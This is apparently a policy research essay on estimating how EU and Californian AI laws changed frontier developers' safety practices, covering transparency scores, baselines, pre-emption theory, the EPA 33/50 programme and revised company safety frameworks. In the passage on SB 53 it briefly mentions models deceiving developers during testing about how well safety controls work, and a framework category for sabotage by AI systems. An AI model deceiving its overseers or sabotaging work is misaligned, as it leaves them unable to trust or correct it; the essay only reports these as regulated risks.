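Only one of the scoring exercises predates the White House pledges. On 15 June 2023, the day after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers against that position. It identified 22 requirements for developers of general-purpose models and scored the 12 that outsiders could check from 0 to 4 each, for a maximum of 48. Agreement between its scorers (a kappa of 0.74) was higher than in the White House study.

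The open model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most developers scored poorly on copyrighted training data, energy use, reducing risks, and testing.

This is the best available baseline for the effect of the EU's decision to regulate these models, but it is not free of regulatory influence, because legislators were already discussing the rules. Transparency was also falling at the time. OpenAI and Google had both just released major models while openly withholding details of their data and computing power, so a later improvement could partly be a recovery from unusually low transparency that spring.

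The scoring also cannot simply be repeated today, because it measured developers against a draft of the Act. Most of the documentation that the final Act requires is not public, so a team that asked the same twelve questions in 2027 might find little change even if every developer complied fully. Training data is better for comparison, because the final Act requires a public summary of it and most developers disclosed little about it in 2023.

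The researchers may have influenced the law too. In the months after publishing the scores, they "extensively engaged with EU legislators", according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). If legislators wrote requirements to address the weaknesses the scores revealed, the baseline and the law are not independent. The law would then have targeted the weakest areas, and extremely low scores tend to rise somewhat when measured again, even without a law.

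The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a series. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
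| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Evidence | Public information found by the researchers | Reports written by the companies | 7 company reports, 6 compiled by the researchers |

Average transparency scores rose sharply within a few months and then lost most of that gain, but the index itself caused much of the 2024 rise. The researchers asked companies to write reports, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The disclosures were real, but they were a response to a survey, and an evaluator could easily have credited them to the AI Act, which the EU was completing at the time.

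The later fall is even harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues see it as a decline in transparency, and some of it certainly is. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. But the researchers had also made the criteria stricter. A company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, whereas now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some companies also stopped cooperating. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, had written its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025.

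An evaluator can handle the change in companies by comparing only the six that appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The change in questions is harder to handle. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fair but crude, because a single answer would move a company's score by 11 percentage points.

A better approach is to rescore the old evidence with the new criteria. Suppose the companies' 2024 reports, which averaged 58 under the old criteria, would average 46 under the new ones. Then 12 points of the fall would come from the change in criteria, and about 5 from changes in disclosure or in the set of companies. This works only where the old reports contain the information that the new criteria cover. For topics the 2024 criteria left out, the evaluator would have to look for other documents from that year.

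More thorough searching can also make companies' behaviour appear to improve. For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information missing from the manual search for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the manual search found information the agent had missed for 8. The 2023 edition relied on manual searches alone, so it probably overlooked some disclosures, even though companies could contest their scores.

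Comparing two studies on the security of model weights could misleadingly suggest that the EU's duties led more companies to disclose their measures. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such security for 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index were disclosing their security measures. The EU's duties, which include protecting the most advanced models against theft, began between those dates. But the two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, and Wan and colleagues explain that some companies made these disclosures because of the index.

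The 2025 edition is still valuable for evaluating the EU code of practice. Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025, before the code appeared, and could update them in August and September. Wan and colleagues believe the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed but had influenced some of the content. Google, for instance, had added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. Even so, companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than companies that did not. Anyone who compares the two groups in a few years should expect a gap of about that size even if the code has no effect.

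The available scores suit different events:

| Scores | Evidence from | Companies | Possible baseline for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | June 2023 | 10 | White House pledges; EU decision on model duties | Based on a draft law |
| Transparency Index, first edition | Up to October 2023 | 10 | Seoul commitments | Search by hand missed some evidence |
| Transparency Index, second edition | Up to May 2024 | 14 | Seoul commitments; start of EU duties | Companies disclosed more because researchers asked |
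| Wang and colleagues | January 2023 to December 2024 | 16 | Start of EU duties; SB 53 | Silence counts as failure |
| Wan and colleagues | Mostly May to September 2025 | 13 | EU code; EU enforcement; SB 53 | Mostly new questions |
| METR | December 2025 | 12 | Start of SB 53; EU enforcement | Counts elements, not their depth |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | Start of SB 53; EU enforcement | Covers frameworks only |

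### Recovering a baseline nobody took

If no one scored developers at the right time, an evaluator can try to score them later from surviving documents. Model cards are especially useful because developers usually publish them with a new model, so a series of them shows which tests a company reported for each release and roughly when. Safety frameworks often have numbered versions, and the old versions are as important as the latest. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the company removed from the final version in August 2025.

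Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them deep in their websites. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, can help to recover them. A stored copy proves that a page existed by a certain date, but not when it first appeared. If a company's policy page is missing from a copy of its website made on 3 March and present in one made on 20 June, the company published it between those dates. If a government announced a law in May, the evaluator can't tell whether the page or the announcement came first, and should record the dates of both copies.

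Earlier researchers have preserved some evidence too. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 of their scores, and these remain available even if a company deletes the original. METR first compared frameworks in August 2024 and has updated the comparison since, so its older versions preserve passages that companies may have rewritten. Wang and colleagues mention that *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original White House signatories in 2024 what they had done about their promises, and that six replied. Those replies are dated statements from the companies themselves, though they came a year after the pledge.

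An evaluator reconstructing practice before a law needs to leave out anything published after a chosen date, including later blog posts in which a company describes what it used to do. Such posts can still point to older documents, but the company wrote them knowing what the law would require. Wang and colleagues set the opposite limit, telling their search tool to leave out anything from before 2023.

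Old documents also need careful reading, because a research paper may describe a test that the company ran once and never repeated. Anthropic, for example, had written about open-ended searches for unknown risks in 2022 but did not commit to them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for the paper, because it might describe an experiment that the company had since dropped. In a baseline, an evaluator could enter such a practice as "done at least once by 2022", which is weaker than "in regular use" but more informative than zero.

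Scorers who know which documents are older may expect them to be worse. To prevent this, someone else can remove the dates and mix documents from before and after the law, so that the same people score both sets with the same criteria. Model names and other details will sometimes reveal the date, but hiding it where possible takes little effort.

An evaluator could test how well these methods work by using archives to reconstruct the public evidence available in June 2023, scoring it with the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues used, and comparing the results with the scores they gave at the time. If the reconstructed scores were five points lower on average, the gap would be a rough estimate of how much evidence has since disappeared. Without such a check, lost documents make past practice look worse than it was, which makes any later law look more effective.

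### Marking what public documents cannot show

A score of zero can mean several things, and a baseline should distinguish them. At a minimum, an evaluator needs separate labels for practices the company has shown evidence of, practices it has only promised, practices for which the search found nothing, and practices that do not apply to the company. A company may also say that it keeps the details of a practice confidential, and this should have its own label because searching further would be pointless.

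With these labels, the evaluator can report a range, counting every unknown as a no for the lower limit and as a yes for the upper limit. For the security of model weights at the end of 2024, companies had shown sufficient evidence for 8 of the 45 applicable scores. If the other 37 all count as unknown, the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. A rise in the publicly documented figure after a law passes could therefore mean that the law made companies much more secure, or only that it led them to disclose more.

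For public reporting, there is no range, because the signatories had promised to publish this information. A company that didn't publish it had broken its promise, so the average of 64% needs no correction for undisclosed compliance, provided that the search was thorough. The same is true of laws that require publication. Public documents can therefore provide a good baseline for SB 53's requirement that developers publish a safety framework, but a much weaker one for its requirement that they follow it.

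Outside reviewers with access to a company's internal records could fill some of this gap. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning reviews of whether they were following their own safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. These reviews would be far more useful as a baseline if they recorded when staff started each practice, as well as whether staff were following it at the time of the review.

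## Telling anticipation of law from other reasons to act early

Even a complete, well-dated record of early practice would not show why developers acted, and the size of a law's effect depends on why.

The main explanations for early action predict different things:

| Reason for early action | What we would expect to see | Part of the law's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for an expected law | Effort grows as the law becomes more certain, and includes duties outsiders can't see | Yes |
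| Pre-emption (acting to make a law less likely or weaker) | Effort peaks while the law is undecided, and stops short of what the law would require | Depends on the counterfactual |
| Customers and reputation | Effort follows contracts, scandals and competitors | Usually not |
| Concern about safety | Effort follows the danger of the models, and sometimes exceeds the law | No |
| Legislators copying practice | The practice is older than the first draft | No, though the law may keep it going |

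If the EU had never considered regulating AI models, developers would have had no EU law to pre-empt, so pre-emptive frameworks are part of the effect of the EU's decision to regulate. But if California had rejected SB 53 in September 2025, legislators could have tried again a year later, and developers would still have wanted to look responsible. Pre-emptive frameworks are therefore not an effect of SB 53 when the comparison is with its rejection.

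Preparation and pre-emption also respond differently to a law's passage. Suppose a law would cost a developer $20 million more than the voluntary policy it prefers. If publishing the policy cuts the chance of the law from 50% to 40%, pre-emption is worth $2 million. Another developer takes the 50% chance as given and expects early preparation to save it $3 million if the law passes, so preparing is worth $1.5 million. Once the governor signs the law, the value of pre-emption falls to zero and the value of preparation rises to $3 million. In reality, developers keep some motive to pre-empt, because officials still have to write guidelines and legislators can amend the law.

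Customers' demands are harder to classify than the table suggests. Consumers may not reward responsible companies, since some evidence suggests that they care mostly about price (Stanford GSB, 2019). AI developers also sell to businesses, which may want documentation for legal reasons. If a European bank asks a developer for test results because the AI Act will soon apply to the bank, the developer is responding to a customer, but the request is still an effect of the law.

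A company's motive for a practice can change while the practice stays the same. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, finds that companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts when there is no active regulator, and to preempt public regulation when there is one. A developer could have started a testing programme for its reputation in 2022 and continued it in 2024 to influence legislators.

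### How voluntary action can prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett built the standard model of pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000). The model concerns pollution and has three stages. First, companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the result determines how much more the companies must clean up. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

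Campaigning costs consumers money and effort. They stay out of politics if:

U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f

Suppose companies voluntarily clean up 6 units, and a law would raise that to 10. Each unit is worth $1 million to consumers after allowing for higher prices, and it would cost them $4 million to organise and lobby for the law. The 4 extra units would be worth no more than the campaign cost, so consumers gain nothing by campaigning, and 6 voluntary units are just enough to prevent the law. The companies clean up less than the law would have required, and neither side pays for a political fight.

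The threat of a law does not always lead companies to act voluntarily. If organising is very expensive for consumers, the companies face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, preventing the law may require so much clean-up that the companies would rather fight the law than clean up voluntarily. Between these extremes, companies voluntarily clean up more as organising gets cheaper.

In this model, companies either do enough to prevent the law or do nothing voluntarily. AI developers published safety frameworks, and legislators passed laws anyway. The developers may have misjudged what would satisfy legislators, aimed for a weaker law rather than none, or had reasons unrelated to law. Voluntary clean-up is also binding in the model, for example because companies build it into their factories. A company can quickly rewrite a safety framework, which should make the framework less convincing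 to legislators.

Companies also have an incentive to leave pre-emption to others, since all of them benefit if the law fails. Maxwell and colleagues show that pre-emption is possible in more situations when companies can coordinate, for example through a trade association. Few companies develop frontier AI, and several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so coordination should be fairly easy.

They studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution could itself affect membership, they used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped.

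This fits pre-emption, but also other explanations. States with many environmentalists probably have more customers and employees who dislike pollution. Maxwell and colleagues describe the chemicals as unregulated, but Congress had ordered new limits on toxic air pollutants in 1990, so some factories may have been preparing for rules they knew were coming. The study is stronger evidence that public pressure reduces pollution than that it does so through pre-emption.

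*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides more direct evidence that pre-emption can work. In its experiments, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If AI works the same way, Meta's refusal to sign the EU code weakened any pre-emptive effect of the other companies' signatures. But the experiments tested attitudes to environmental rules, and a legislator who is less keen on a bill may still vote for it.

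Companies do not always keep the promises they make under threat. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. AI developers faced no comparable inspections before August 2026. An evaluator who concludes that a developer wrote its framework because of a coming law should therefore take particular care to check whether staff followed the framework.

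### The 33/50 programme

EPA's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme for the same 17 chemicals, shows how easily evaluators can credit a pledge with changes that had other causes. Launched in February 1991, it asked companies to cut their releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It offered participants good publicity and had no penalties for companies that refused to join or missed the targets. EPA measured both cuts against releases in 1988, more than two years before the programme existed.

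EPA (1999) reported that the companies had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early, mainly through the efforts of those that joined. Releases fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, but they had already fallen to 1,265 million by 1990. Companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds, and they had already cut 164 million, or 44% of that, by 1990, before anyone asked them to pledge.

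While the programme was still running, Congress's auditors reported in *Toxic Substances* (GAO, 1994) that about 40% of the reductions between 1988 and 1992 came before the launch, and that companies outside the programme accounted for about 26%. These shares overlap because outsiders made some of the early cuts. According to EPA's final figures, total releases were 824 million pounds lower in 1995 than in 1988, and participants' cuts after 1990 made up 406 million pounds, or 49%, of that drop. The programme's direct effect on participants could therefore explain at most about half of the reduction.

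Some of that half also had other causes. Releases of reportable chemicals outside the programme fell by 25% between 1990 and 1995. The 17 target chemicals also included substances that damage the ozone layer, which the United States was phasing out under the Montreal Protocol. Releases of one of these, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995. The phase-out can't explain the whole decline, since releases of the other target chemicals fell by half.

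An evaluator might try to remove these influences by comparing participants with non-participants. Between 1988 and 1995, releases fell by 64% among companies that joined and by 40% among those that did not, which suggests an effect of 24 percentage points. EPA's totals give these average yearly rates:

| | Before the programme, 1988–1990 | During the programme, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −10.8% a year | −14.6% a year |
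| Non-participants | −3.6% a year | −8.5% a year |
| Gap | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

Participants were already cutting three times as fast as non-participants before the programme began. Both groups then sped up, non-participants by slightly more. If the original gap would have continued anyway, the programme had no effect on the companies that joined. But two years of early data are limited evidence, and the programme may have influenced non-participants too, because EPA invited about 7,500 companies and only 1,294 joined. The threat of regulation applied to both groups, so comparing them can't measure its effect.

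Researchers using better methods reached a similar result, though not unanimously. Innes and Sam (2008) reported that an early study by Khanna and Damon found that the programme led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, argued that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 plants belonging to companies that had joined the EPA's 33/50 program. Some of the plants had made their own commitments, but these were not associated with lower releases. Because every plant's company had joined, the comparison can't show whether joining changed a company as a whole. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* also used plants' own commitments, but it covered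 1988 to 1995 and found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster.

The researchers could at least agree on how much companies had released, because a law required factories to report it. The data on AI developers' early practice are weaker, because developers chose what to publish. A study that credited the White House commitments of July 2023 with everything developers had done since January would repeat EPA's mistake.

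### Clues to a developer's motive

Timing is the easiest thing to check, but acting soon after legislative news is weak evidence that a developer anticipated a law, because there is so much AI legislation that most actions will follow some news by chance. Suppose an evaluator counts any action within 30 days after one of ten events spread evenly over a year as a response. The windows cover 300 of the 365 days, so a framework published on a random day has an 82% chance of being counted.

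An evaluator can choose a few important events in advance and predict which way each should push developers. Unexpected events are best, because companies can't have reacted to them beforehand. Even then, timing rarely shows whether companies are preparing for a law or trying to head it off, since they may do either when they learn that a law has become more likely. Their behavior after the law passes is more informative.

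Another check is whether the companies with the most at stake did the most to act early. The 33/50 studies that Vidovic and Khanna review provide some evidence that they did, since plants with more inspections or past penalties were more likely to join. But one study found that plants in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join, even though Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in such states. Perhaps activists make empty promises riskier, so pressure leads to fewer pledges but more real reductions. Counting AI pledges could therefore mislead evaluators about where legal pressure had the most effect.

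In AI, the companies most exposed to regulation are also the largest, with the most customers and the most capable models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company worried about dangerous models would probably test those most carefully even without a law. Comparing models within one company avoids some of this problem, because the AI Act sets a later deadline for models released before August 2025. If a developer documented a July 2025 model poorly and a similar September model well, the legal deadline is a likely reason. If it documented both well, the reason may be customer demand, habit, or the lower cost of using one procedure for every model.

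The wording of a company's policy can be better evidence of anticipation than its timing. Companies that care about safety might independently commit to testing models before release. A specific detail is less likely to be a coincidence. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and if a company adopted the same limit just after it appeared in the bill, the company had probably read the bill. Google's decision to add harmful manipulation, which the EU code names, to its list of risks is a similar clue. The evaluator must first check that the drafters did not take the detail from an earlier company document. Matching wording shows only that the company knew about the draft, and the company may not have changed its testing.

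The cost and visibility of what developers did also help to distinguish their motives. A company that wants to impress legislators or customers has most reason to do things they can see, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that modest efforts may be enough. A company preparing for the AI Act must also write technical documentation that outsiders can't normally see. Documentation dating from well before August 2025 would be strong evidence of preparation. A published framework alone would prove little, because companies tend to do the cheapest things first whatever their motive.

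When a company takes a burdensome step that no upcoming law requires, this suggests it is concerned about safety, or perhaps its reputation. Anthropic and G42 committed to outside compliance reviews before California's working group published its final report, so they probably weren't anticipating SB 53. It is harder to rule out that they were anticipating the EU code, because drafts were circulating from November 2024.

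### When a law fails or is late

A company that began a practice because it expected a law has less reason to continue if the law is vetoed, postponed or repealed. These events therefore allow a test that is not possible when a law takes effect as planned. A drop in activity soon afterward is fairly good evidence that expectation of the law had sustained the activity. The absence of a drop is much harder to interpret, because the company may have had other reasons all along, may have already paid for the work, or may expect the law to come back.

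Most of the Seoul signatories' new frameworks appeared in early 2025, months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That timing fits the Seoul deadline much better than it fits the bill, so the bill seems at first to have had little influence.

The veto did not end the pressure on developers, though, so a more specific test would use duties that appeared only in SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which SB 53 does not. If a developer began building that ability in the summer of 2024 and abandoned it in October, the bill would be the obvious explanation.

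The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules offers a different test. Companies still expect the duties, so a company preparing only for the law should slow down rather than stop, while one whose customers demand the same safeguards should carry on as before. But companies had some warning of the delay. Caroli and Uuk's *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (July 2025) described industry pressure to "stop the clock" on the EU's rules, including a letter from 46 chief executives. A company that expected the campaign to succeed could have slowed its preparations a year before the official change, leaving no slowdown to observe in 2026.

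The postponed rules cover uses such as hiring software, so a slowdown among companies selling it would be weak evidence of whether frontier developers test for catastrophic risks.

Colorado's law on discrimination by AI is the clearest case of anticipation alone, because its original duties never applied. Any testing that companies did to meet those duties between May 2024 and May 2026 was done in anticipation. An evaluator could ask companies that operated in Colorado what they did in those two years and what they stopped afterwards. Legislators replaced the law, so the evaluator would have to exclude any practice that the new law also requires.

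In all three cases, recurring costs are better evidence than documents, because a company must decide again with each new model whether to pay outside testers. If a company paid for tests of its last three models before a veto and none of its next three, that is some evidence that it had been acting in anticipation of the law. An evaluator would still have to check whether the later models were less capable or the company was short of money.

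### Laws that copy existing practice

SB 53's supporters openly described it as based on developers' voluntary commitments. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) said much the same when it endorsed the bill.

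Some passages are close to earlier pledges. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in the White House commitments of 2023. The EU code asks signatories to define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and to explain which safeguards each level needs. Anthropic's 2023 policy was built on the same idea. The main duties compare as follows:

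| Duty | Earlier voluntary version | What the law or code changed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Anthropic's 2023 policy; Seoul commitments | Companies without a framework must write one |
| SB 53: publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model | White House promise to publish reports; developers' model cards | A fixed time for publishing, with penalties |
| SB 53: report serious incidents | General White House promise to share safety information | A 15-day deadline and a state office to report to |
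| SB 53: follow one's own framework | The company's word | Penalties for breaking it |
| EU code: match safeguards to levels of risk | Anthropic's 2023 policy | Oversight by the AI Office |
| EU code: protect model weights | White House commitments; 11 of the 12 frameworks METR compared | Oversight by the AI Office |

On paper, the duties to write and publish changed least, and the duties to report incidents and keep promises changed most. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them during testing about how well its safety controls work, a requirement Wiener's office calls a world first. An increase in such reports after January 2026 would be much better evidence of the law's effect than a published framework, though it could also mean that models had become more deceptive.

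SB 53 requires less in one respect than the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to halt models that were too risky. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its thresholds and follow its own framework, but the framework need not include a rule for halting models.

To work out who copied whom, an evaluator has to check whether each passage appeared before the first public draft of the EU code. Anthropic published its levels of risk in September 2023, more than a year before that draft, so it can't have taken them from the code. A framework from February 2025 could have borrowed from the drafts, but the drafters could also have borrowed from an earlier version of the framework.

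*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies already did or promised. It shows where the two overlap, but the evaluator still needs the date of each company document. The company and the legislator may also both have copied someone else. Anthropic credited a non-profit organisation with the idea behind its policy, and, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts drafted the EU code.

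High compliance on the first day of such a law does not show that the law worked. The five companies that Brookings names as subject to SB 53 had all published frameworks before it took effect on 1 January 2026. An evaluator who checked that day could have accurately reported 100% compliance, but the count would have been the same the day before. The law would so far have had no effect on that count, unless some of the companies had published because they expected a law.

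Legislators may copy a policy that a company wrote partly because it expected a law and wanted to influence its content. In that case, the prospect of a law helped cause the practice, even though the practice came first. Two years before SB 53, Anthropic's chief executive described his company's policy as a prototype for regulation. The date of a policy's first draft can show that the company did not copy the law's text, but not that it never expected a law.

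### Sceptical and favourable readings

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the bill was last amended. By then, legislators had dropped the audits and cut the penalties. A sceptic would say that Anthropic supported a law that cost it little, bound its competitors to the same rules, and made a stricter law less likely. The company had criticised the technical requirements in SB 1047 and praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead.

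On a favourable reading, Anthropic had adopted expensive safeguards because it thought they were necessary, and wanted a law so that competitors could not gain an advantage by skipping them. When it endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the bill companies could face growing incentives to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes. It also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. These requests are some, but not strong, evidence against pure pre-emption, since asking for a stricter rule places no burden on a company unless legislators agree.

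The same disagreement applies to the industry as a whole. Caroli and Uuk write that the EU code missed its May 2025 deadline partly because of criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. A sceptic could conclude that developers published voluntary policies while trying to weaken binding rules. But not every developer lobbied for the same thing, and a company can sincerely care about safety and still think a particular rule is badly written.

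If developers improved their practices early out of concern for safety, they would have done much the same without any law, so the improvement is not part of the law's effect. If they acted only because governments were threatening to regulate, the threat caused the improvement. An official who wants to defend the AI Act therefore has a reason to attribute early preparation to the threat, while a company that opposes regulation has a reason to attribute it to concern for safety. Evaluators should be wary of both accounts and look at what developers do next.

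Promises to halt development or deployment can help show why companies acted early, because most frameworks contained them in December 2025 and SB 53 does not require them. Companies that made these promises mainly to avoid a stricter law have less reason to keep them now that a milder one has passed, so they should drop them sooner than companies that made them out of concern for safety. Competition could still lead a sincere company to abandon its promises, so the evaluator would also need to know whether it did so soon after the law passed or only when a rival was about to overtake it.

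## Projecting voluntary practice without the law

After evaluators judge why developers acted early, they still have to estimate what those developers would have done next without the law. A baseline records practice on one day, but the law's effect in 2027 depends on what practice would have been that year without it. Voluntary practice might have spread, stayed the same or weakened by then.

Suppose eight of ten developers have promised to publish a safety report with every major model, and do so. A law then makes such promises enforceable, and two years later the same eight still publish their reports. Suppose also that without the law, competition would have led one of them to stop in the first year and two more in the second. The law's effect is then one more developer publishing after one year, and three more after two years. A before-and-after comparison would show no effect, because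 the number of developers publishing stayed at eight.

| Voluntary reporting without the law | Developers reporting after two years, without the law | With the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Stands still | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Weakens | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The negative effect could arise if a ninth company was about to start publishing reports, then decided that obeying the law was enough.

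The soft drinks researchers could extend a trend from regular measurements. AI evaluators have too few comparable measurements for that, so their best evidence is how developers have revised their own policies.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most prominent retreat came from the company that published the first safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards before the company trained or released sufficiently dangerous models. If a model in training became too capable for the existing security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model.)

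Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In a footnote to its old promise, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The new policy still provides for delays, but only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have the risks under control.

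Other parts of the policy became stronger:

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if required safeguards are not ready, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Weaker |
| Security against state attackers | Required for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the industry | Weaker |
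| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed | Weaker |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No category of its own | New category | Stronger |
| Public risk reporting | Summaries when releasing a model | Also a full report every three to six months, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Also a review of risk reports in limited cases | Stronger |

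Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more powerful models. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

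The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that other developers would now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He still thought announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse, but they came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

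If they were right about that, the revision lowered what Anthropic promised without changing what it would have done. An evaluator should then project a decline in promises but not in practice, especially since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. A yes-or-no count like METR's could give both versions the same score despite the change in promises, because both contain some conditions for halting development.

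### OpenAI ties its safeguards to its rivals'

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

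Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. In the first version, a model reached the highest level of this risk if its output could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found this unconvincing and argued that society's need to respond to persuasive AI did not excuse OpenAI from dealing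 with it.

Dropping persuasion was a retreat, while the clause about rivals only describes when a retreat would be allowed. The clause is still useful for projection because it links one developer's behaviour to another's. Suppose each of ten developers has a 20% chance of weakening its safeguards. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five do so is about 3%. If they all make the same choice, it is 20%. Evaluators should therefore treat a widespread retreat as more likely than a count of individual retreats so far would suggest.

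### Missing reports and late tests

Developers have also failed to follow policies they had not revised, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. In 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that most large developers already published safety policies and model cards, "albeit inconsistently". The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, but they would be a reason to check whether OpenAI had stopped running some tests.

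A company can also change a rule so that what was once a lapse no longer counts as one. In an October 2024 note on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. Its old policy required tests every three months, and the new one allowed six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be true, and a three-day delay is trivial, but a round of tests finished after five months would be on time under the new policy and two months late under the old one. Zvi complains more generally that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

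An evaluator therefore needs to record both the company's standard and whether the company met it. Otherwise, a rising rate of compliance with voluntary policies could hide a decline in practice.

### Evidence that voluntary practice could hold or spread

Writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 had all just published their first frameworks. He saw the announcements as a sign that the industry was taking its pledges seriously.

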